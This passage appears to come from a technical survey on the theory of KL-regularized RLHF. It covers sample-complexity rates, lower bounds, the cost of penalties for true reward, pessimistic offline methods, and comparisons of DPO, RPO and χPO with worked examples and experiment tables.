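Bounding the two average errors separately ignores that they nearly cancel. In the two-response example at β = 1, if the fitted reward difference is 1.1 instead of 1 and the whole error is on the better response, the average error is 0.0750 under the learned policy and 0.0731 under the regularized optimum. Separate bounds would allow a gap of 0.148, the sum of the two. The averages differ by only 0.0019, and the KL term removes about half of that, leaving a gap of 0.00095.

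This is the quadratic rule described earlier. The penalty makes the regularized objective curve downward around its maximum, so a small error δ in the reward lowers the objective by only about δ²/β. Zhao and colleagues prove that the gap is at most 1/β times the squared error, averaged over the responses of a policy built from a reward between $\hat r$ and $r^*$. Squared errors fall as $1/n$, so the gap falls as $1/(\beta n)$, and a gap of ε takes about $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ samples.

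Expected reward without a penalty has no such curvature. It is linear in the response probabilities, so it can be maximized by putting all the probability on one response, and a small error in the reward can switch the learned policy from one response to another. KL divergence is only one way to add curvature. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) obtain comparably fast rates for every strongly convex penalty, meaning one whose curvature never falls below some positive level, although they measure regret against an opponent that plays its best response.

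### What the fast rates assume

A bound in terms of squared error is useful only if the error is small on the responses that count. The 2024 method of Zhao and colleagues secures this in two stages. The first collects about $D^2/\beta^2$ responses from the reference policy. Here $D^2$ is their reward-based coverage coefficient, the largest squared disagreement between two candidate rewards on one response relative to the average. That much data pushes the error below β on every response. An intermediate policy fitted to this data then gives each response at least about 1/55 of the probability that the analysis could require. The second stage collects about $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ further responses from that intermediate policy. The total is

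$$\frac{D^2}{\beta^2} + \frac{1}{\beta\epsilon},$$

multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions and, for comparisons instead of numerical ratings, by a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ now bounds the reward itself.

Earlier analyses multiplied the coverage term in the sample count by $1/\epsilon^2$. Here that term does not grow as ε shrinks, but it grows quickly as β shrinks. If $D^2 = 10$ and the target gap is 0.005, the first stage takes 1,000 samples and the second takes 2,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, they take 100,000 and 20,000. With linear rewards, $D^2$ can be as low as the order of the number of features if the reference policy's responses are varied enough. Ji and colleagues point out that, in general, a coverage constant like this one can be arbitrarily large.

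In 2025, Zhao and colleagues removed the coverage assumption for online learning with numerical ratings. Their algorithm is optimistic: it adds a bonus to the estimated reward of any response it is unsure about, large enough that the total almost certainly exceeds the true reward. Optimism improves the squared-error bound in a specific way. The policy over which one averages the error is now the learner's own current policy. Whenever the current policy overrates a response, it tends to give that response, receives a rating for it, and corrects the estimate. Over $T$ rounds, the regularized gaps add up to about

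$$\frac{d_{\mathcal R}\,\log|\mathcal R|\,\log T}{\beta},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d_{\mathcal R}$ is their eluder dimension, which measures how often a new response can surprise a learner who has fitted all the earlier ones. The average gap per round therefore falls roughly as $1/(\beta T)$, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ in the earlier analyses. Zhao and colleagues expect the result to carry over to comparisons by known techniques, but they prove it for ratings.

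The bonus takes a lot of computation because the learner has to search over all the reward functions that still fit the data. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learner doesn't need it. In each round, the paper's algorithm fits a reward by maximum likelihood, takes the regularized optimum for that reward without adding a bonus, and compares a response from the resulting policy with one from the reference policy. This works because the KL penalty keeps every candidate policy near the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regularized optimum for any reward function gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every candidate to some degree, so the learner doesn't need to explore deliberately.

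That ratio also enters the bound. The regret of greedy sampling is logarithmic in $T$ but carries a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which Ji and colleagues quote as $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$. The offline version needs

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{6\,e^{\,2/\beta+1}}{\beta}\cdot\frac{C\,\log|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon}$$

comparisons for a high-probability guarantee, where $C$ measures how well the dataset covers pairs of responses from the reference policy. (I leave out the dependence on the permitted failure probability.) The first fraction is about 120 at β = 1 and about 80 billion at β = 0.1. In simulations with six responses and five-dimensional features, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods. But those simulations used β = 1, where $e^{1/\beta}$ is just 2.7, so they are no test of what happens under a weak penalty.

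All of these results assume that the family of candidate reward functions contains the true one. Hong and colleagues also analyze the case where it doesn't. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best function in the family. Their bound on regularized regret gains a term of about $T\zeta^2/\beta$, which grows linearly with the number of rounds, so the guaranteed average gap never falls below about $\zeta^2/\beta$. If ζ = 0.05, this floor is 0.025 at β = 0.1 and 0.25 at β = 0.01. Their algorithm also requires either the value of ζ in advance or a search over a range of values.

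### Where the fast rate begins and ends

The rate $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ cannot hold for every β, since it would become infinite as β goes to zero, and learning to maximize plain reward takes only about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. Zhao and colleagues prove that when β is below 1/4 and ε is below 1/256, some problems require at least

$$\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon},\,\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\right) = \frac{1}{\epsilon\,\max(\epsilon,\beta)}$$

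samples, times the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. The fast rate applies to targets ε below β, and the slow rate to targets above it.

A calculation from the lower-bound proof by Liu shows where the switch comes from. Suppose there are two responses with equal reference probabilities. One is better by Δ, and the learner cannot tell which. Whatever policy it chooses, its regularized gaps under the two possibilities add up to at least

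$$2\beta\,\log\cosh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\beta}\right).$$

This gap is about $\Delta^2/(4\beta)$ when Δ is much smaller than β, and about Δ when it is much larger. With $n$ noisy ratings, no learner can reliably detect a difference much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$. Setting Δ to $1/\sqrt n$ gives an unavoidable gap of order $1/\sqrt n$ up to about $1/\beta^2$ samples, and of order $1/(\beta n)$ after that. The change happens at about 100 samples for β = 0.1 and about 10,000 for β = 0.01. Under a strong penalty, the regularized optimum divides its probability almost evenly between two responses of similar quality, so the learner loses little by confusing them.

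Ji and colleagues prove the same pattern for online learning with one prompt, $K$ possible responses and $T$ rounds of noisy ratings. If β is at least $\sqrt{K/T}$, the total regularized gap is at most about $(K/\beta)\log^2 T$. If β is smaller, the total is about $\sqrt{KT}$ and no longer depends on β. Their lower bounds are $(K/\beta)\log T$ for larger β and $\sqrt{KT}$ for smaller β, so only a logarithmic factor remains unsettled. The more general 2025 bound, applied to this case, has a factor of $K^2$ instead of $K$. With 10 responses and 100,000 rounds, the threshold is β = 0.01.

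For problems with many steps, the sharpest result is from November 2026. Liu considers a Markov decision process with $K$ state–action pairs and an effective horizon of $H$ steps, in which the learner knows the rewards and can request a random next state from any pair. The number of samples required is

$$\frac{K H^3}{\epsilon\,\max(\epsilon,\beta)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, with a matching lower bound as long as ε is at most of order $\min(H, H^2/\beta)$. A very simple method achieves it: estimate the transition probabilities by observed frequencies and solve the regularized problem as if those estimates were exact. The best previous bounds for the fast regime grew as $H^5$.

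Liu also simulated the hard case from the lower-bound proof, with $H = 40$ and four values of β. The average gap fell as $1/\sqrt N$ until $N$, the number of samples per pair, reached about $H^3/\beta^2$ (64,000 at β = 1), and as $1/N$ after that. The gap stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted curve from a hundred to thirty million samples per pair. On randomly generated problems, the constant in the $1/N$ regime was several orders of magnitude smaller than in the worst case.

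The simulations confirm that the two regimes are visible at ordinary sample sizes. They apply to language models only by analogy, because in text generation the transitions are trivial and the reward is unknown, whereas Liu's learner knows the reward and has to learn the transitions. The one-step results of Zhao, Ji and their colleagues are closer to RLHF and follow the same pattern.

### What a true-reward target costs

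To get from these bounds to true reward, recall that for any comparator $\pi^\circ$ the conversion identity gives

$$J(\pi^\circ) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \text{regularized gap} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

More data shrinks only the first term. The second term bounds the bias, the reward lost because of the penalty, and shrinks only when β does. To guarantee a reward gap of ε, β can be at most ε divided by the comparator's divergence from the reference. Substituting a β proportional to ε into $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ gives $1/\epsilon^2$.

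Suppose the comparator has a divergence of 1 and the permitted gap, ε, is split equally between bias and the regularized gap. For ε = 0.05, each half is 0.025, so β must be 0.025 and the learner needs $1/(0.025\times0.025) = 1{,}600$ samples.

| Permitted gap ε | Samples for a regularized gap of ε at β = 0.1 | β needed for a reward gap of ε | Samples for a reward gap of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 200 | 0.025 | 1,600 |
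| 0.005 | 2,000 | 0.0025 | 160,000 |

Making the target ten times stricter takes ten times the data on the regularized measure and a hundred times the data on true reward.

Setting β close to zero takes fewer samples than an even split. It leaves nearly the whole allowance for the regularized gap, and the slow-regime formula $1/\epsilon^2$ then gives 400 and 40,000 samples. No other split does better for this comparator, so according to these bounds, the penalty saves no samples when the aim is to match a comparator this far from the reference. It can save some when the comparator is very near the reference. For a divergence $k$ below 1/4, the best split needs about $4k/\epsilon^2$ samples, which is less than $1/\epsilon^2$ but still grows in proportion to it as ε shrinks.

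Liu makes the same point for problems with many steps. With a uniform reference policy, approximating the best unregularized policy to within ε requires a β of about $\epsilon/(H\log|\mathcal A|)$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. This β is below ε, so the problem is in the slow regime and the requirement returns to $KH^3/\epsilon^2$. Liu notes that this agrees with Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022), who used KL regularization to maximize plain reward.

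Even a better conversion could not give the fast rate for true reward. The learner in the earlier example cannot tell which of two responses is better by Δ. If it gives the first with probability $p$, its reward gap is $(1-p)\Delta$ when the first is better and $p\Delta$ when the second is better. These gaps add up to Δ for every $p$ and every β, so one of them is at least $\Delta/2$. Since Δ can be as large as about $1/\sqrt n$ without the learner detecting it from $n$ samples, some problem leaves a reward gap of that order, whether or not the algorithm uses a penalty.

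The contrast is sharper for regret. The two-response example illustrates Ji and colleagues' caution that logarithmic regularized regret may not mean optimal ordinary regret. A learner that plays the regularized optimum at β = 1 in every round has zero regularized regret, but its true reward is 0.269 lower per round than if it always gave the better response, a loss of 269 after a thousand rounds. To compete with the best response, β has to fall as $T$ grows. With $K$ responses and a uniform reference, the ordinary regret is at most about $K/\beta$ from learning plus $T\beta\log K$ from bias. Setting β to $\sqrt{K/T}$ balances the two terms, up to logarithms, and gives $\sqrt{KT}$, the usual rate for problems without a penalty. This β lies on the boundary between Ji and colleagues' two regimes.

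Lowering β also removes some of the advantages of individual methods. In the two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues, the coverage term $D^2/\beta^2$ becomes $4D^2/\epsilon^2$ for the comparator in the table, so coverage again multiplies $1/\epsilon^2$. With $D^2 = 10$, the first stage alone takes 16,000 samples for a reward gap of 0.05. The greedy-sampling bound worsens far more, because its factor $e^{2/\beta}$ is about $5\times10^{34}$ at β = 0.025, which leaves no usable guarantee. If the family of rewards misses the true reward by ζ = 0.05, the floor $\zeta^2/\beta$ on the regularized gap rises to 0.1, twice the permitted gap.

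The term $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is an upper limit on bias, and the actual bias can be much smaller. In the two-response example at β = 0.1, the limit is 0.069 for the policy that always gives the better response, but the regularized optimum falls short of that policy by only 0.00005. The better response is common under the reference and its reward is higher by ten times β, so the penalty has little effect. The bias can be large when the best response is rare under the reference. Suppose the reference gives the best response 1% of the time, and every other response has a reward lower by 0.46. At β = 0.1, the regularized optimum gives the best response only about half the time and loses 0.23 in reward, half of the limit of 0.46. More data cannot reduce this loss, because the policy is already the exact maximizer of the regularized objective.

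Language models probably resemble the second case more than the first, since any particular long response is rare. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier RLHF work in which the divergence from the initial model exceeded 25 during training, and they fix β at 0.1 in their own experiments. Those two numbers give a limit on bias of 2.5, but when rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1. A regularized guarantee would then put no useful limit on how much less true reward the learned policy earns than a policy that far from the initial model, although the actual loss might still be modest.

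A guarantee on $J_\beta$ carries over to true reward without loss when the comparator is the reference policy, because the reference has zero divergence from itself and so its bias term is zero. Any policy that does at least as well as the reference on $J_\beta$ earns at least the reference's true reward plus β times its own divergence from the reference. The offline method of Xiong and colleagues provides such a guarantee if the developer sets the baseline $\nu$ to the reference policy's average features. The right-hand side of their bound is then zero when the comparator is the reference, so with high probability the learned policy is no worse than the model before preference training, however poor the dataset's coverage.

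### When a small gap takes no data

Being no worse than the reference is a modest achievement, and under a strong penalty it is enough to produce a small regularized gap. The limit of $1/(8\beta)$ on the reference policy's gap, mentioned earlier, follows from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for variables confined to an interval. For rewards between 0 and 1, the lemma gives

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r^*/\beta}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r^*]}{\beta} + \frac{1}{8\beta^2}.$$

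Multiplying both sides by β makes the left side the best possible value of the regularized objective and the right side the reference policy's true reward plus $1/(8\beta)$. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so its regularized gap is at most $1/(8\beta)$. Liu's multi-step version of this bound is $H^3/(8\beta)$.

At β = 2.5 this limit is 0.05, so a developer who collected no preferences and did no training would meet the first target in the table. At β = 25 the same developer would meet the second. Lower bounds for the regularized gap therefore come with restrictions, such as Liu's condition that ε be at most of order $H^2/\beta$, because a large enough target can be met without any data. At β = 0.1 the limit is 1.25, which is too large to be informative. The reference policy in the two-response example has a regularized gap of 0.43 at that β, so reducing the gap to 0.05 requires learning.

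Strong regularization also limits how much true reward learning can add. As $1/\beta$ increases, the expected reward of the regularized optimum grows at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, which is at most 1/4. So even a learner who knew the true reward exactly could gain at most $1/(4\beta)$ over the reference by maximizing the regularized objective, or 0.1 at β = 2.5.

For this reason, ε is more informative as a fraction of the reference policy's gap than as an absolute number. When β is large, the learned policy's gap is about $\mathrm{Var}(\delta)/(2\beta)$ and the reference's is about $\mathrm{Var}(r^*)/(2\beta)$, with both variances taken over the reference policy's responses. Their ratio is about $\mathrm{Var}(\delta)/\mathrm{Var}(r^*)$, which does not depend on β. To close 90% of the reference's gap, the reward model's error variance must be a tenth of the reward's variance,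 whether β is 5 or 50. Similarly, substituting $\epsilon = c/(8\beta)$ into the fast-rate formula $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ gives $8/c$, which is also independent of β. In this regime, a larger β appears to reduce the number of samples needed because the same progress is measured on a smaller scale.

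## What can be guaranteed about true reward from a fixed dataset?

A fixed dataset supports guarantees about true reward only for comparator policies whose responses resemble the ones people have judged. The fitted reward is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses. Training moves probability toward the responses it scores highest, but some of these may barely appear in the data, so their scores are unreliable.

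Huang and colleagues ask whether the resulting loss is unavoidable because the comparisons contain too little information, or whether the usual algorithms waste some of the information they have. The answer depends on the comparator. No method can reliably match a comparator policy that mostly gives responses missing from the data. Matching a well-covered policy is possible, but some popular methods fail to do it.

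### Greedy and pessimistic learners

Write $\hat r = r^* + \delta$ again for the fitted reward and its error. For any comparator $\pi^\circ$,

$$J(\pi^\circ) - J(\hat\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\circ}[\delta] + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\circ}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\delta].$$

A greedy learner maximizes the fitted reward, so the bracket is at most zero. The first term is small if the data cover the comparator. The last term can be large because it averages the error over the learned policy's own responses, and training favors those responses partly because the fitted reward overestimates their true reward. Since we don't know in advance which policy training will produce, a guarantee for a greedy learner has to assume all-policy coverage.

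A pessimistic learner replaces the fitted reward with a lower estimate that, with high probability, does not overstate any policy's true value. The last term is then at most zero. This leaves only the amount by which the estimate undervalues the comparator, which depends only on how well the data cover the comparator, so single-policy coverage is enough.

### Linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues show the difference between the two learners in an example with one prompt and four responses. The true weights are $(-1, 0.1, 0.9)$, and the dataset has $n-1$ comparisons of A with B and one of B with C.

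| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The many comparisons of A with B determine the second weight accurately, but only the single comparison of B with C gives information about the first. B is worse than C, but a person still prefers B 27% of the time. When that happens, the maximum likelihood fit makes the first weight as large as the limit on the weight vector's length allows. The last column gives the result for large $n$. The greedy learner then picks A, which is worse than D by 1.0. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because B and C are still compared only once. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$, and for large $n$ it is about 0.27.

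Their pessimistic learner starts with a confidence set of all weight vectors close enough to the fitted one to be plausible given the data. It scores each policy by its lowest value under any weights in the set, then picks the policy with the highest score. If the set contains the true weights, A's score is at most its true reward of −0.9. C scores exactly 0 because it has no features, so in that case the learner never picks A. With enough data, it picks D.

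Let $\bar\Sigma$ be the comparison matrix $\Sigma$ from before, divided by $n$. When it is invertible, the pessimistic policy satisfies, with probability at least $1-p$,

$$J(\pi^\circ) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/p)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^\circ)] - \nu\,\big\|_{\bar\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $c$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ and $\nu$ are the slope and the baseline vector, as in the offline bound of Xiong and colleagues. With $\nu = 0$ the norm is close to 1 for D, which depends only on the second feature. For A it is about $\sqrt n$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in front, so A's estimate stays uncertain at any sample size.

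The baseline $\nu$ matters because comparisons only measure differences between responses. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). They differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives no information about the first feature. With $\nu = 0$, the first response looks completely uncovered, even though the data measure what a learner needs to choose between the two. Setting $\nu$ to (1, 0) brings the norm down to at most 1. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $\nu$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

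They also prove that if the norm can be as large as $\Lambda$, every algorithm loses at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem. Pessimism therefore makes nearly the best possible use of the data, at least when the reward is linear in known features. For smooth nonlinear rewards, their bound on the estimation error contains a term that doesn't vanish as $n$ grows. The method also can't be run directly on a neural network.

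### A supervised loss as a form of pessimism

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* extends pessimism to general families of reward functions. Its measure is expected true reward, and it contrasts this explicitly with the penalized measure of Xiong and colleagues. The KL penalty is part of the algorithm only. The learner solves

$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\;\Big\{\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) + L(r)\Big\},$$

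where $L(r)$ measures how badly the reward $r$ fits the comparisons and $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is a baseline policy that the data cover. For each policy, the inner minimization looks for a reward function that fits the data tolerably but gives that policy a low value. A policy that depends on poorly covered responses scores badly, because many reward functions that dislike those responses fit the data equally well.

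The resulting bound holds against any comparator and shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons in the dataset. It contains the square of the comparator's coverage coefficient, which measures how large the average error in reward differences is on the comparator's responses relative to the typical error on the dataset.

This max–min problem is hard to solve for a language model. If the maximum and minimum can be swapped, though, it reduces to the ordinary DPO loss plus a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which is lower when the model gives the baseline policy's responses a higher probability. In practice, those are the responses people preferred. The paper calls the method RPO, and Huang and colleagues call it DPO+SFT.

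An example in the paper shows the effect of adding the supervised loss. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy gives them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. The dataset is one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. The DPO loss is lowest when the second response has zero probability, no matter how the rest is divided. A policy that splits its probability equally between the first and third responses therefore minimizes the DPO loss, but its true reward is 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference policy. Adding the supervised loss moves all the probability to the first response.

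RPO did modestly better than DPO in experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so the standard error is up to about four percentage points and neither result is clearly different from an even split. RPO also scored higher on two public benchmarks. On one of them, the ten-point MT-Bench, it scored 7.38 against DPO's 7.28 for one model and 7.92 against 7.69 for the other.

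Huang and colleagues object to the swap because the theorem that permits it needs a condition that holds when the family of rewards is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two reward functions in the family is also in the family. Linear rewards form a convex family, as do all functions whose steepness is within a given limit. Neural networks of a fixed size don't, because the average of two networks' outputs is generally not the output of a third network of that size. Without convexity, the max–min guarantee still holds, but it no longer extends to the loss that people can optimize in practice.

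### Replacing KL with χ²

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, χ²-preference optimization or χPO, changes one function in DPO. Let $z = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the density ratio, the factor by which the trained policy has raised or lowered a response's probability, and write $z^+$ and $z^-$ for the ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Both methods choose the policy that maximizes

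$$\sum \log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(z^+) - \beta\,\phi(z^-)\big).$$

DPO uses $\phi(z) = \log z$, and χPO uses $\phi(z) = z + \log z$. (χPO also clips the difference inside σ to twice the range of the reward.)

The new function comes from a different penalty. The χ² divergence from the reference policy is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,(\mathcal{C}^\pi - 1),$$

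where $\mathcal{C}^\pi$ is the coverage coefficient defined earlier, the average of $z$ over the policy's own responses. So a χ² penalty is a penalty on poor coverage. On its own it can drive some probabilities to exactly zero, and then one can't recover the reward from the policy, as a DPO-style loss requires. Huang and colleagues therefore penalize the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. The best policy under this mixed penalty satisfies $r^*(x,y) = \beta\,(z + \log z)$ plus a constant for each prompt, and substituting that into the likelihood of the comparisons gives the χPO loss. The KL part can have any positive weight up to that of the χ² part without changing the guarantee.

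Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the family Π of candidate policies contains the optimum for the mixed penalty, and the reward differences implied by any candidate are at most $V$. Define $s^2 = V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/p)/n$. Then with probability at least $1-p$, χPO satisfies, up to constants,

$$J(\pi^\circ) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; s\,\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\circ}} \;+\; \beta\,\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\circ} \;+\; \frac{s^2}{\beta}$$

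for all comparators at once.

The first term is the statistical error in estimating the comparator's reward, which doesn't depend on β. The second is bias, the reward lost because the penalty discourages moving as far from the reference as the comparator did. The third is the loss from overoptimization, which grows as the penalty weakens. If $s = 0.01$ and the comparator's coverage coefficient is 4, all three terms equal 0.02 at β = 0.005. The bias term rises to 0.2 at β = 0.05, and the overoptimization term rises to 0.2 at β = 0.0005.

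Setting β to $s/\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\circ}}$ makes the bound of order $s\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\circ}}$, so the number of comparisons needed for a reward gap of ε is proportional to $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\circ}/\epsilon^2$. This is the slow rate expected for true reward. A developer who doesn't know the coefficient can set β to $s$ and get a bound of order $s\,\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\circ}$. The factor $e^{4R}$ is about 55 for $R = 1$ and about 485 million for $R = 5$. Huang and colleagues regard this exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

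### Why χ² tracks the error and KL doesn't

The fitted reward has a small average squared error over the reference policy's responses, and the question is how large the error can be under another policy. Measure errors relative to a response from the reference policy, so that the constant which comparisons can't identify drops out. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\delta| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[z\,|\delta|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[z^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\delta^2]}\,,$$

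and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[z^2]$ is exactly $\mathcal{C}^\pi$. If the typical error under the reference policy is $s$, the average error under π is at most $s\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^\pi}$.

The third term of the theorem follows from this. Training can overrate the learned policy by at most $s\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}}$, while the χ² penalty lowers the policy's objective by $\beta(\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}-1)/2$. The penalty grows faster than the possible error, so the error minus the penalty never exceeds $s^2/(2\beta) + \beta/2$, however far the policy moves. The argument does not require the data to cover the learned policy in advance.

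KL divergence grows too slowly to bound the error in the same way. Suppose a response has a reference probability of 1 in 20,000, and the fitted reward is too high by 1 for that response and correct for all others. The root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.007. A policy that gives this response half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference has an average error of 0.5. This is the maximum under the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, since the policy's coverage coefficient is about 5,000. Its KL divergence is only 4.3. At β = 0.01, the KL penalty is 0.043, less than a tenth of the error, while the χ² penalty is 25. If the response were ten times rarer, the coverage coefficient would be ten times larger, but the KL divergence would rise by only 1.15.

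The two penalties also differ in the largest density ratio that their optimal policies can have. Under the mixed penalty the ratio is at most of order $1 + R/\beta$, while under KL alone it can reach the order of $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R = 1$, these expressions equal 11 and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, and 101 and about $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. The policy can therefore promote a response with a high fitted reward much more under KL alone, but under either penalty it can suppress a response with a low fitted reward almost completely.

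The assumption about $V$ caps every candidate policy's density ratio at about $V/\beta$. Huang and colleagues argue that this cap follows from the penalty rather than from a separate assumption of all-policy coverage: any family of bounded rewards produces policies that satisfy it, and one can discard the rest without losing the optimum. Using the cap alone in an all-policy bound would also give a weaker result, because it leaves an error of order $s/\sqrt\beta$ in addition to the bias, and the best $\beta$ then gives a rate of only $n^{-1/3}$. In an appendix, they give a guarantee that doesn't involve $V$ for a version with a separate reward model and a slightly smoothed χ² penalty.

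The assumption that preferences come from a reward is harder to remove. Real preferences can be cyclic (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), in which case no reward function represents them. The natural target is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two such problems in which the data cover a target policy well (no density ratio above 2), yet every algorithm has a constant expected shortfall on at least one of them, however many comparisons it gets. Covering the target isn't enough because one also has to know how it fares against other policies.

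### A problem with four responses

To compare DPO and χPO directly, Huang and colleagues use one prompt, $n$ comparisons and four responses.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Reward under the rival hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rare good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Common bad | (n−2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

The learner knows that one of the two reward functions is true. The probability that neither rare response appears in the data is at least 0.06, and about 0.135 when $n$ is large. In that case both reward functions fit the data equally well, and the analysis assumes that the learner picks the wrong one. (Choosing by coin toss would halve the chance of failure.) We can't expect the learner to match the rare good response, whose coverage coefficient is $2n$. But it should easily match the safe response, whose coefficient is 2.

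At $n = 10{,}000$, exact calculation of the two policies gives the following losses in true reward relative to the safe response.

| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.0012 |
| 0.05 | 0.344 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.020 |

DPO multiplies the rare bad response's probability by an exponential factor, which is large enough to outweigh its rarity when β is small. For every β up to $1/(2\log n)$, or 0.054 here, DPO's loss stays above a positive constant however large $n$ is. χPO multiplies the same response's probability by a factor roughly proportional to $1/\beta$, so the resulting probability is at most of order $1/(\beta n)$. With β of order $1/\sqrt n$, the theorem guarantees χPO a loss of order $1/\sqrt n$.

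At β = 0.05, DPO also lowers the probability of every response in the data, including the common bad response and the safe response, which falls from 50% to 31%. Developers have often seen DPO make both preferred and rejected answers less likely. In the 7-billion-parameter experiments described above, the supervised loss kept the probability of the preferred answers notably higher.

The last row of the table shows a limit of this example, which is that with one prompt, a well-chosen $\beta$ gives DPO the same rate as χPO. DPO recovers above the threshold, and at $\beta = 1/\log n$, about 0.109, its loss is almost exactly $1/\sqrt n$. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO does better than χPO, because χPO's mixed penalty is stronger for a given $\beta$ and leaves more probability on the common bad response.

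An appendix result closes this gap by adding a second prompt, which comes up half the time. There the safe response earns a small reward, $\log 2/(2\log n)$, and the others earn nothing. Earning that reward requires a small β, but a small β can cause a large loss on the first prompt. With probability at least 0.06, DPO loses at least 1/16 for every β up to $1/(2\log n)$ and at least $\log 2/(16\log n)$ for every larger β. χPO's loss is still of order $1/\sqrt n$. Halving a loss that falls as $1/\log n$ requires squaring the number of comparisons. However, the separation takes a lot of data to appear. At a million comparisons, the lower bound on DPO's loss is about 0.003, while $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.001 before constants.

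The same result covers DPO+SFT with any weight on the supervised loss, and the example shows why convexity matters. A convex family would also contain the average of the two hypotheses, which gives both rare responses a reward of 1/2. When the data can't separate the hypotheses, the supervised loss is lower for that average than for either hypothesis. The resulting policy gives the rare good and rare bad responses equally often, so it earns about as much on them as on the safe response. With only the two original hypotheses, the supervised loss is the same for both, so the tie remains.

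### Tests on language models

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts. They started from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on example summaries, trained it with each method under the same general settings, and had GPT-4o judge the resulting summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
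|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO was far more robust to long training and to a weak penalty. At the standard DPO setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods were indistinguishable, and that was also the best setting for each. χPO policies also stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence at the same β. Part of its advantage in the lower rows may therefore come from a stronger penalty overall, which DPO could get from a larger β. The experiment supports the claim that χPO degrades less when the settings are poor. It doesn't establish that χPO reaches a higher true reward when both methods are well tuned, and Huang and colleagues themselves call the evaluation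 preliminary.

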